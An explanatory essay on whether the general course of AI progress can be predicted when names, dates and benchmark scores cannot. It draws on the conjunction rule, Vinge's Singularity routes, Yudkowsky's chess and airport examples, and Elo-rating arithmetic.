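# Can the general course of AI progress be predicted when its names, dates and benchmark scores cannot?

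## Broad and specific predictions about AI

People have been predicting the future of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and their predictions vary widely in detail. Some predict only a general direction, such as machines taking over more of the mental work that now requires trained people. Others name a product, a year or a test score. Several well-known writers on AI think they can predict the direction with some confidence but can hardly predict the details at all. Other forecasters think these writers give up on the details too early, and some critics doubt that anyone can predict even the direction.

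Someone in December 2026 might predict that AI models will be better at programming and scientific reasoning by the middle of 2027. They might also predict that in the second quarter of 2027 Google will take first place, with a score of 72, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in coding, science and office work. The top score in November 2026 was 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A person could be nearly sure of the first prediction and much less sure of the second, which could fail even if models improve. Anthropic might keep the lead, Google might not release its model until July, or Artificial Analysis might change its tests.

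A *broad prediction* is a claim about the direction or end state of AI progress that could come true through many different sequences of events, or *paths*. A *specific prediction* fixes part of the path by naming a product, company, date or number.

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine Wired, makes the same distinction for technology in general. He told Newsweek in 2016 that long-term trends are predictable, while products and particular institutions are "completely unpredictable". In Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, he compared technology to rain falling in a valley, where nobody can predict a drop's exact path but it will run downhill. He considers telephones inevitable, but not the iPhone. The telephone's history fits this view fairly well. Alexander Graham Bell got the master patent, but Elisha Gray had a rival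 claim, and in *Progression of the Inevitable* Kelly counts at least three other people who had built working models years earlier. Someone in 1870 could have correctly predicted telephones without knowing of Bell. But Kelly chose the example in hindsight, so it illustrates the distinction better than it supports the idea that people can tell in advance which technologies are coming.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill humanity, divide predictions into "easy calls" and "hard calls". Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their easy ones. A lottery ticket will lose, however the buyer picks the numbers, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, although nobody can predict where each molecule will end up. They consider the arrival date of dangerous AI a hard call. On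 the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they cite the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. The odds behind lotteries and melting ice are well understood, and much of the dispute is about whether AI progress has anything comparable.

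### What a prediction can be specific about

Specific predictions about AI mostly concern *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. Such predictions can be wrong in several unrelated ways.

Product names are the least reliable part of a prediction about AI. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight notable models that AI companies released in ten days of November 2026. Google called its new ones Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, where it had previously used "Pro" and "Flash". A forecaster who had expected a strong "Gemini 4 Pro" that month would have been wrong only about the word "Pro".

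Which company leads is a more substantial question, and the answer keeps changing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in January 2026, narrowly ahead of models from Anthropic and Google, as The Decoder reported in *New Artificial Analysis benchmark...* Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had replaced it by February (The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*), and in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The answer also depends on the ranking. Arena, a website that ranks models by users' blind votes, put Gemini 4 Carbon first overall and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh in the week of 16 November. On Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, Fable 5.2 came first and Carbon fourth, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The prediction "Anthropic will be ahead in November 2026"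 therefore can't be judged true or false unless it specifies a ranking.

Scores have a similar problem, because testers can change the tasks behind them. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks on which testers score AI models, usually as a percentage solved. FrontierMath, for example, consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take experts hours or days. In January 2026, although no model had got worse, the top score on Artificial Analysis's index fell from 73 to 50 because the company had replaced three older tests.

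A predicted score also usually comes with a date, which can be wrong even when a model reaches the score. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes forecasters who predicted a FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. OpenAI's o3 model had passed their median forecast by the end of 2024, with a score of 24%. Numerical forecasts can still be accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the same benchmark was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%.

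A predicted date can be wrong by almost any margin, even when the general prediction is right. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 1903 the New York Times estimated that mathematicians and mechanics would need one to ten million years to develop a flying machine. Read literally, the newspaper correctly predicted that people would build one, but the Wright brothers flew theirs about two months later.

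Forecasters can choose which of these details to predict. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's month-by-month scenario starting in 2025, predicted broadly that coding tools would behave more and more like independent workers, and specifically that they would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by mid-2025. The scenario gives many dates and quantities but does not predict which company will lead. It uses an invented company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one.

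### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule relates the probabilities of the two predictions about 2027. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called it perhaps the simplest law of probability. The probability that A and B are both true cannot exceed the probability of A alone, because every possible future that contains both also contains A, so adding a condition to a prediction never makes it more probable.

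Some made-up numbers show how fast the drop can be. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to the direction (models improve), 40% to a named company taking the lead if they do, and 25% to a stated quarter if both of those hold. The probability of all three together is

$$0.90 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.09$$

or 9%. The second and third figures are conditional: each assumes that the earlier parts of the claim have come true. A forecaster who multiplied unconditional figures would get the wrong answer wherever the parts affect one another.

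The 90% and 9% estimates are consistent, and 9% may well be the highest probability that any combination of company and quarter can get. In 10% of cases the direction is wrong, and in 81% the models improve but the company or the quarter is wrong. So if the detailed prediction fails, and the forecaster learns nothing else, confidence in the direction should drop only from 90% to about 89% (0.81 divided by 0.91). Forecasters who got the details wrong can fairly use this to defend their broad prediction. But it also means that the failure barely tests the direction, which matters for whether anyone can score broad predictions.

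The rule shows only that a broad claim is more probable than its own detailed versions, so a broad claim can still be unlikely. The broadest prediction in this debate, that AI development will end in *superintelligence* (an AI that does better than the best humans at nearly all mental work), names no company or year. Someone who gives it a 20% probability, and keeps the other two figures from the example, should give the detailed version 2%. The broad claim is then ten times as probable as the detailed one but still more likely false than true. The rule also doesn't apply to two claims when neither contains the other. "OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will release a new model during 2027" names three companies and a year, yet it is much more likely to come true than the prediction that superintelligence will ever arrive.

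A claim's breadth depends on how much probability lies on the futures that would make it true. Its wording is a poor guide to this, and so is how daring it sounds. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who supposedly said of a ten-passenger aircraft that nobody would ever build a bigger one. The remark contains no name, date or number, but one larger plane from any manufacturer was enough to refute it. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky gives the opposite example, "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor." This sounds daring, but he considers it safe because humor would be a very particular feature for a mind to have, and the claim covers all the minds without it.

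People often judge a specific prediction to be more likely than a broader one that must be true if the specific one is. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the two events together, so the forecasters rated the combination more than three times as likely as one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that the invasion supplies a cause for the suspension. People naturally consider how likely a suspension would be if the Soviet Union invaded, and that higher probability raises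 their estimate for both events together.

Adding detail to an account of the future can therefore make it more credible, even though the added detail makes it less probable. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies this result to futurists. He considers a scenario in which China breaks an arms-control agreement on nanotechnology, and asks how its author knows that the country will be China.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, agrees in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vaguer statements are more likely to be true. But he thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is improbable, partly because other people can then say where they disagree. The AIs in the scenario have one particular set of goals, to which he recalls the team assigning a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Any other specific choice would also have been unlikely.

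Lifland also points out that a scenario in which nothing strange ever happens is itself a long conjunction, since every month has to be uneventful. If some dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome for any single month is that it doesn't happen. But over two years, the chance that it never happens is $0.97^{24}$, or about 48%, assuming the months are independent.

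These percentages are useful only if the people who state them have good *calibration*, meaning that the things they predict happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. A guest interviewed by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, explained that of 100 things that someone predicts at 50%, about 50 should come true. Results for AI are not encouraging. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website questions such as how well the best AI system would do in a programming contest by 2027, and had them give ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On that question the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could turn out right, even though readers were free to answer "between 0 and 100".

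### Predictions without dates

It is tempting to treat "AI will do X by year Y" as the standard form, and everything else as a prediction with a piece missing. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, use a wider definition: a prediction is anything that "constrains our expectation of the future". They sort predictions about AI into four types:

- Timelines and outcomes, which say when AI will reach some milestone. Alan Turing's estimate in 1950 of a 30% pass rate on his test by 2000 is one.
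- Scenarios, which say what follows if certain conditions hold. The economist Robin Hanson's is that human-level AI, if it is easy to copy and cheap to run, will cause mass unemployment.
- Plans, which say that a certain method will work if someone carries it out, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
- Philosophical claims, which Armstrong and Sotala call "issues and metastatements". The physicist David Deutsch's claim that AI needs a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology belongs here, as do arguments that AI is impossible.

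Of the four types of prediction, only timelines need a date, but the other three still rule things out. A later version of the classification, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. The paper compares impossibility claims to the law of conservation of energy. That law implies that every perpetual motion machine anyone builds will fail, which is about as broad as a prediction can be but still informative.

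Some philosophical claims about AI rule out much less than they seem to. Armstrong and his colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Bruce Edmonds that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The argument is compatible with a machine that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it does not prove that AI is impossible, and it excludes very few futures. Armstrong and Sotala describe a general trade-off in which each caveat makes a prediction more likely to be true but reduces the number of futures it excludes. A writer can therefore make a broad prediction as safe as he likes by adding caveats, but it will tell the reader less.

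Their classification also helps explain why a prediction may have good reason to lack a date. Armstrong and his colleagues separate "grind", progress that comes reliably from work and money, from "insight", progress that requires a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. To illustrate insight, they asked how anyone would predict when somebody would settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that was then still open. If AI depends on such insights, a forecaster may have grounds for saying that it will come but very poor grounds for naming a year.

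The 2012 paper is better known for a mistaken finding, that experts' dates for human-level AI looked no different from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each person had reached a prediction, not whether the person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The four types do not depend on that finding.

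There are four competing views on how much of AI's course people can foresee. Yudkowsky argues that a person can predict an outcome without knowing the path to it, as a chess novice can expect a grandmaster to win without knowing the moves. Forecasters who work from trends think the overall pace of progress is regular enough to extrapolate, even though individual results are not. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, thinks people can usefully forecast many of the details as well. Sceptics think nobody can foresee even the general course.

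## Vinge's argument: expecting an event without knowing how it will come about

The idea that a person can expect an outcome without knowing the path to it is older than Yudkowsky's chess comparison. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was a science-fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 (SF Encyclopedia, *Vinge, Vernor*). In March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, an event he called the Singularity. He did not claim to know which technology would bring it about.

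### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways it could happen:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
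- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge considered the number of routes "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". He also expected the last step to be a surprise, perhaps even to the people taking it, and imagined a researcher protesting afterwards, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

Vinge's guesses about which route would come first look poor now. He thought that amplifying human intelligence with networks and interfaces was probably "a much easier road" than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He also wrote that the Internet might be the first route to succeed. In a September 1998 mailing-list discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked the possible outcomes and put first a very fast transition through "fine-grained" distributed systems, which are networks of small processors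 spread through everyday objects. AI did not appear by name in his top four. In 2026 the systems closest to what he described are AI models running in data centres, so a forecaster who had bet on Vinge's favourite route would be doing badly, unlike one who had bet only on the event.

Vinge based his dates on hardware. The first three routes depend largely on better computers, which had been improving along what he called an "amazingly steady curve". In a later reprint he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The mathematician I. J. Good, whom he quoted, had thought in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine"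 would more probably than not arrive in the twentieth century.

Nobody knew how much hardware machine intelligence would need. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Some thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believe, so the machines could be short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge accepted that if this group was right, the Singularity might never happen.

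His window still had four years to run in December 2026, and Vinge (2010) had told an AI conference that he was keeping to the schedule. But he also wrote more plainly in the essay that the event would occur "during the next thirty years". Read literally, that period ended in 2023, before any machine could outdo humans across the board. Because he never attached a probability to "surprised", it is hard to say how much an arrival in 2035 should count against him.

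### How the routes add up

If an event happens whenever any of several routes works, it is at least as probable as the most likely route, because the event happens in every future where that route works. It is more probable still if another route might work when the most likely one fails. Adding an alternative to a prediction can therefore only raise its probability or leave it unchanged, which is the reverse of the conjunction rule.

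Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of four routes has a 30% chance of success by some date. Suppose also that they are independent, so that the success or failure of one tells a forecaster nothing about the others. Each then fails with probability 0.7, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76$$

or 76%. A forecaster with these numbers should expect the event and yet bet against every single route to it.

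Vinge's routes are not independent, because they all need better hardware. So suppose there is a 60% chance that good enough hardware arrives in time, and that each route then has a 50% chance, independently of the rest. Each route still has a 30% chance overall (0.6 times 0.5), but the chance of at least one success is now

$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.5^4) \approx 0.56$$

or 56%. The missing 20 points come from futures in which the hardware never arrives and all four routes fail together. Extra routes can't make up the difference. With ten of them, the independent figure would climb to 97%, while the second would stay just under 60%.

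Shared conditions also change what a forecaster should learn from failures. If three of the routes have definitely failed, a forecaster who thinks the routes are independent still gives the fourth a 30% chance. One who thinks they all depend on the same hardware should cut that to about 8%, since three failures suggest that the hardware isn't good enough.

If four routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds could be anywhere from 30%, if all four succeed in exactly the same futures, to 100%, if they overlap as little as possible. The argument's strength depends mostly on how much the routes have in common, and Vinge knew that they had a lot in common. In 2010 he described them as "concurrent and interacting", though in the same talk he called the breadth of projects "one of the strongest arguments" for expecting the Singularity. Breadth protects the prediction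 against an obstacle on one route, such as surgeons never finding a safe way to wire a brain to a computer, but much less against an event that could block them all, such as a nuclear war.

Vinge did have an answer to one obstacle that could block every route, a ban. He argued that every advance in automation gives such an economic and military advantage that any country forbidding it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. This applies the several-routes argument to countries, and it has the same weak point, because a restriction that bound every country would stop them all. Vinge thought such a restriction impossible. He concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", so most of the uncertainty is about whether it can happen.

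Robin Hanson raised a different objection in the open discussion in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). When another participant, John Clark, remarked that "you only need one path to go somewhere", Hanson replied that these conversations kept breaking up into lists of possibilities, so no single view got enough criticism to make progress. This seems right as a warning about the arithmetic, which needs a probability for each route. If nobody has examined the routes closely, a supposed 30% might really be 3%, and four independent routes at 3% give only an 11% chance that at least one works.

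### Where Vinge thought extrapolation stops

Vinge was much less confident about what would follow the event, a doubt that came from a failed story. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described the hero of his "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine Analog in 1966, as a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. He then tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. Analog's editor, John Campbell, rejected that story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

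Vinge came to agree, and recalled in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* that straightforward extrapolation of technology had led him to a character whose thoughts he could not work out. He concluded that extrapolation fails once such minds exist, and that new models must replace the old ones. By 1993 he thought other science-fiction writers were running into the same "opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but their extrapolations now led to it in the near future.

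Vinge was fairly confident that the Singularity would arrive, but not about what would happen afterward. Human researchers would make the progress leading up to it, using machines that had been improving steadily for decades, while later progress would come from minds that humans might be unable to follow. In 2010 he asked himself whether people had learned any more about the world after the Singularity and answered no, but for the years leading up to it he answered "maybe yes".

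It is less clear how much Vinge thought would be unknowable. In a 1995 Wired interview with Kevin Kelly, which Elon University includes in its collection of predictions, he said that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". Hanson objected that a mind capable of abstract thought should be able to understand a higher one at least in general terms. In his published replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but the claim he called "very credible" was the milder one that progress would be qualitatively different and harder to understand than in the past.

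Hal Finney, another participant in the 1998 discussion, used a butterfly to argue for the milder version. A butterfly knows almost nothing about people, but it treats them as large animals to avoid, and its model works at that level of detail. Vinge himself had suggested a prediction of this kind, about results but not methods. He thought superhuman minds could perhaps achieve any goal that humans can state and objectively measure, though he accepted that some clear goals would remain out of reach. Vinge's principle, which others later named after him, likewise rules out predicting a stronger agent's exact actions but not the outcome.

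In a 2008 interview published by Orban (2024) in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge still held, more firmly than most people, that we cannot see beyond the event. He allowed that this might not matter if humans became smarter along the way. Moravec had told him in 1982 that he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to understand what was going on.

### What would count against the prediction

Vinge opens the 1993 essay by stating flatly that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years. His later statements are more careful. In the September 2005 talk he called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" but "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario". The most likely of several outcomes can still have a probability below 50%, and Vinge was comparing only the non-catastrophic ones. In his 1998 ranking, the second most likely outcome was that no Singularity would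 happen because people never learned to manage complex software.

Vinge also became wary of the method he had used to reach his dates. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised computing professionals not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. He recommended working out several scenarios and watching for signs of each, but admitted that this would not cover every surprise.

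Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described the main alternative to the Singularity, which he called the Age of Failed Dreams. In it, hardware keeps improving for a while, but nobody finds out how to "do the software". Ever larger projects fail, some so badly that their sponsors abandon them. For example, a bug in a fully automatic air-traffic system sends a dozen aircraft to the same point. Customers stop paying for faster chips that no one can exploit, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) fails before it reaches any physical limit. Research into new materials then stagnates for lack of better computers, and by 2040 the Singularity has still not happened.

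For the millennia after that, he sketched three futures. In one, nations return to nuclear confrontation and destroy themselves. In another, a smaller population enjoys a long golden age. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, he thought the third was the most probable.

In 1993 Vinge wrote that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s if the brain was far more powerful than most people assumed, or if machine intelligence was impossible. This would happen because designers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing new machines. By 2010 the fastest computers were performing more than a thousand trillion operations a second, and Vinge judged that hardware was still on the path Moravec had projected.

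The second symptom concerns software. In his 1998 replies Vinge invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each tenfold improvement in computers would then add the same amount to what programs can do. He did not claim that this was true, but he suggested how to tell whether the world was heading that way. If programmers kept engineering large systems by deterministic, step-by-step methods, that would be better evidence than failed projects, since some projects would fail in any case. If the most powerful systems instead came from non-deterministic methods resembling biology, he would expect the Singularity. In April 2005 he listed programming as "training/teaching" among the possibilities.

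This sign has favoured Vinge's argument. Companies train the frontier models of 2026 on data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and demand for advanced chips has risen. Both facts are evidence that the conditions his routes share can be met. In the illustrative calculation, a forecaster who became certain of the shared condition would raise the event's probability from 56% to 94%. But the 94% still assumes that each route has a 50% chance once the condition holds, and the two facts provide little evidence about whether that assumption is right.

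## Yudkowsky's chess argument: knowing who will win but not the moves

Vinge expected extrapolation to fail once there were minds smarter than any human. A weak chess player facing a world champion has a small version of the same problem. In two 2008 blog posts, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky used chess to work out what such a player can still predict. He described himself as a very weak player who played about two games a year, and imagined facing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion.

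Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves exactly, because anyone who could would play at least as well as Kasparov by making the move they predicted for him in each position. They would also have to predict his mistakes, which Yudkowsky considers a problem of psychology rather than chess.

But Yudkowsky does know something about the moves. Kasparov is more likely to open by moving his king's pawn two squares than by moving the pawn in front of his king's knight. He won't choose a move that lets Yudkowsky checkmate him on the next turn. He probably won't leave his queen where Yudkowsky can take it, although a strong player might give up a queen for a reason that a weaker player can't see.

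These guesses are more useful than forecasts that are only well calibrated. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, someone who gives each a probability of 1/37 is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them will happen, but the forecast is useless. The forecaster lacks what Yudkowsky calls discrimination, the ability to tell true from false. Suppose two people take a quiz of ten yes-or-no questions. One is 90% sure of every answer and gets nine right, while the other is 80% sure and gets eight right. Both are well calibrated, but the first discriminates better.

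Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two men's moves apart, so he would predict the same next move for either man, the best one he could find. His belief that Kasparov is a great player therefore barely affects his guesses about moves, and it must have some other content.

The belief does affect Yudkowsky's prediction of the result. He expects the game to end in one of the positions that count as a win for Kasparov. An enormous number of positions do, so the prediction is very vague about the final board. But an enormous number of others are draws or wins for Mr. G, and any of them would prove the prediction false. The better Yudkowsky thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a Kasparov win.

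### The drive to the airport

In Yudkowsky's other example, which has no opponent, a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each intersection he can't tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight, yet he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to take completely different streets.

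Other predictions can skip the intermediate steps too. If someone turns a coin over once a minute, starting from heads, we can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without going through each step. But we can use the same rule to work out the face after 37 minutes, whereas Yudkowsky can predict his friend's destination but none of the turns on the way.

He can predict this without a map or even the address they start from, but he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. The prediction can fail if any of these is false. A friend who moved to the city yesterday might be clever and well-meaning and still get lost.

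Chess meets all these conditions unusually well. The rules define winning, a player's past games show how strong they are, and both players can see the whole board. People dispute whether AI in the outside world meets the same conditions.

A reader who commented under *Belief in Intelligence* thought there was nothing strange about the airport example. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader explained that the system selects its actions for their result, so an observer who knows this doesn't need to know the actions. This seems right, and it means the argument applies to any system that can correct for whatever happens on the way, within the limits of its power, even if the system has little intelligence. On a cold enough night, the heater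 will run continuously and the room will still be below 20°C.

Yudkowsky used the term "optimization process" for such cases because he wanted one broader than "intelligence". He included natural selection, where biologists can't predict the exact form of the next organism.

### Vinge's principle and Vingean uncertainty

Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, names both halves of the chess argument. The half about moves is *Vinge's principle*, which Arbital's page of that name defines as the claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play.

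The restriction to complicated domains is necessary because most adults can work out the best moves in noughts and crosses, so no machine could surprise them with a better one. The word "exact" is necessary too, because Yudkowsky's argument about copying Kasparov's moves shows only that a weaker player can't predict all of them. The player could still predict many, for instance when there is only one sensible way to recapture a piece.

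One reader of the Arbital page objected that a person with enough paper could work through every calculation of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, and so predict all its moves. This is correct, but Arbital claims that the designers of such a program give up the ability to predict its moves without machine aid. Someone who does all the calculations on paper is running the program very slowly, and the game would be over long before they had the first move. The principle is best read as a limit on what people can foresee with their own judgement in the time they have.

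Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had written its criterion for choosing moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how someone considering a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less confident of predicting its exact actions and more confident of the final outcome. It explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own, which puts it closer to Hanson and Finney than to Vinge's stronger statements about an unknowable future.

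Arbital goes further and argues that people could recognise intelligence without knowing its goal. If explorers found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables were an efficient way to carry electricity, even if they did not know what the electricity was for. The explorers would know less than Yudkowsky does about his friend, since they could not say what the machine would achieve.

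### An opponent that moves at random

Yudkowsky argues that a forecast of the result is more than a summary of many forecasts of moves. His best argument uses an imaginary opponent, based on Kasparov in his version and on Deep Blue in Arbital's. Suppose a weak player can say, for any position, how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. A computer then picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Arbital calls this opponent RandomBlue.

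The weak player's forecast of the next move is the same against both opponents, because RandomBlue draws its moves at random from that forecast. But the player should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily. RandomBlue has only the player's own chess knowledge and uses it badly. The player always makes the best move they can see, but RandomBlue makes that move only as often as the player expects Deep Blue to make it.

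Suppose the player notices a possible queen sacrifice and thinks it has a 5% chance of being the best move on the board and a 95% chance of simply losing the queen. If the player trusts Deep Blue to play it only if it is best, the player should give Deep Blue a 5% chance of playing it, so RandomBlue will also play it 5% of the time. If Deep Blue does sacrifice its queen, the player should be almost certain that the move is good, since Deep Blue would otherwise have played something else. If RandomBlue does, the move is still 95% likely to be a blunder.

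Such blunders add up over a game. If the player gives a total of 5% in each position to moves that are in fact terrible, the chance that RandomBlue makes at least one of them in 40 moves is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

or 87%. A program as strong as Deep Blue would avoid nearly all of them.

When a player sees a move they thought unlikely, they should therefore expect to do worse than before if Deep Blue made it, and better if RandomBlue did. Something like this happened with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. According to material published by the Future of Life Institute, human professionals expected a strong opponent to build up visible territory early, and when AlphaGo didn't, they thought it was making mistakes. But AlphaGo's objective was to win, by any margin. Someone who expected a different move should have concluded that their expected move was worse than they had thought,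 or that AlphaGo's was better.

The rules of probability seem to forbid a player from forecasting different results against two opponents while assigning their moves the same probabilities in every position. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. Every complete game is therefore equally likely against both opponents, provided the player replies to them in the same way. Since the rules of chess determine who won each game, a player who multiplied out all the probabilities would have to give both opponents the same chance of winning.

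Nobody can do that calculation, because there are far too many possible games. Yudkowsky explains that he is not *logically omniscient*, meaning he doesn't know everything that follows from what he knows. He has rough probabilities for single moves but none for whole games, and his confidence that Kasparov will win comes from different evidence, mainly Kasparov's record. If he could multiply out his move probabilities, the result would be about right for the random opponent but badly wrong for Kasparov, so he would have to revise those probabilities. A reasoner with unlimited computing power and a copy of Deep Blue's program would not have this problem, because it would give 100% probability to the move Deep Blue was going to make. RandomBlue, using those probabilities, would then play exactly like Deep Blue.

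Yudkowsky and Soares return to the point on their book's website, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* The rules of chess determine a vast structure of possible games, and neither humans nor Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can see all of it. A stronger player knows more about that structure, so each of their surprising moves is evidence of a fact the weaker player didn't know. Such a move can change the weaker player's forecast of the result, even though the rules were clear from the start.

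### How certain the result is

Chess organisations have a standard way to forecast results without looking at any moves. An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, named after Arpad Elo, who devised the system. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the formula that the American chess federation uses for established players. If one player's rating is higher than the other's by $d$ points, the stronger player's expected score is

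$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. The 400 is partly a historical accident. American chess players already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players, according to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), and Elo wanted a gap of one class to give the stronger player about 75%. With 400 in the formula, it gives 76%.

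For a gap of 818 points, such as between ratings of 2,818 and 2,000, the calculation is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-818/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.0090} \approx 0.991$$

so the stronger player should score about 99%. If Kasparov's rating were only 100 points above Mr. G's, his expected score would be 64%. The predictability of the result thus depends on the gap between the players. Two superb players of equal strength would each make moves that Yudkowsky could not foresee, and he could not foresee the winner either.

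An expected score of 0.991 is not quite a 99.1% chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a win. The stronger player might win 98.2% of the games and draw the other 1.8%. The formula is also only an approximation. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, compared it with about 2.1 million games between people rated at least 2,000 and found that much weaker players did somewhat better than it predicts. In his fitted model, a 2,400-rated player with the white pieces would perform as if rated 2,573 against Magnus Carlsen, who was then rated 2,872. That raises the weaker player's expected score from about 6% to 15%, though Berg warned that the estimate might be less accurate for someone as strong as Carlsen. For two people 818 points apart, 99% may therefore be a little high. Among chess programs rated above 2,900, Berg found that the favourites instead did better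 than the formula predicts.

Information theory offers a way to compare uncertainty about the result with uncertainty about the moves. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss and two bits are equivalent to a choice among four equally likely moves. Suppose that, after using everything they know, a weak player has two bits of uncertainty about each of a champion's next 40 moves. The total is

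$$40 \times 2 = 80 \text{ bits}$$

which is equivalent to picking one out of about $10^{24}$ equally likely sequences. Now suppose that the same player is 99% sure that the champion will win, and gives the remaining 1% to a single alternative. The uncertainty about the result is

$$-0.99 \log_2 0.99 - 0.01 \log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

or about a thousandth as much.

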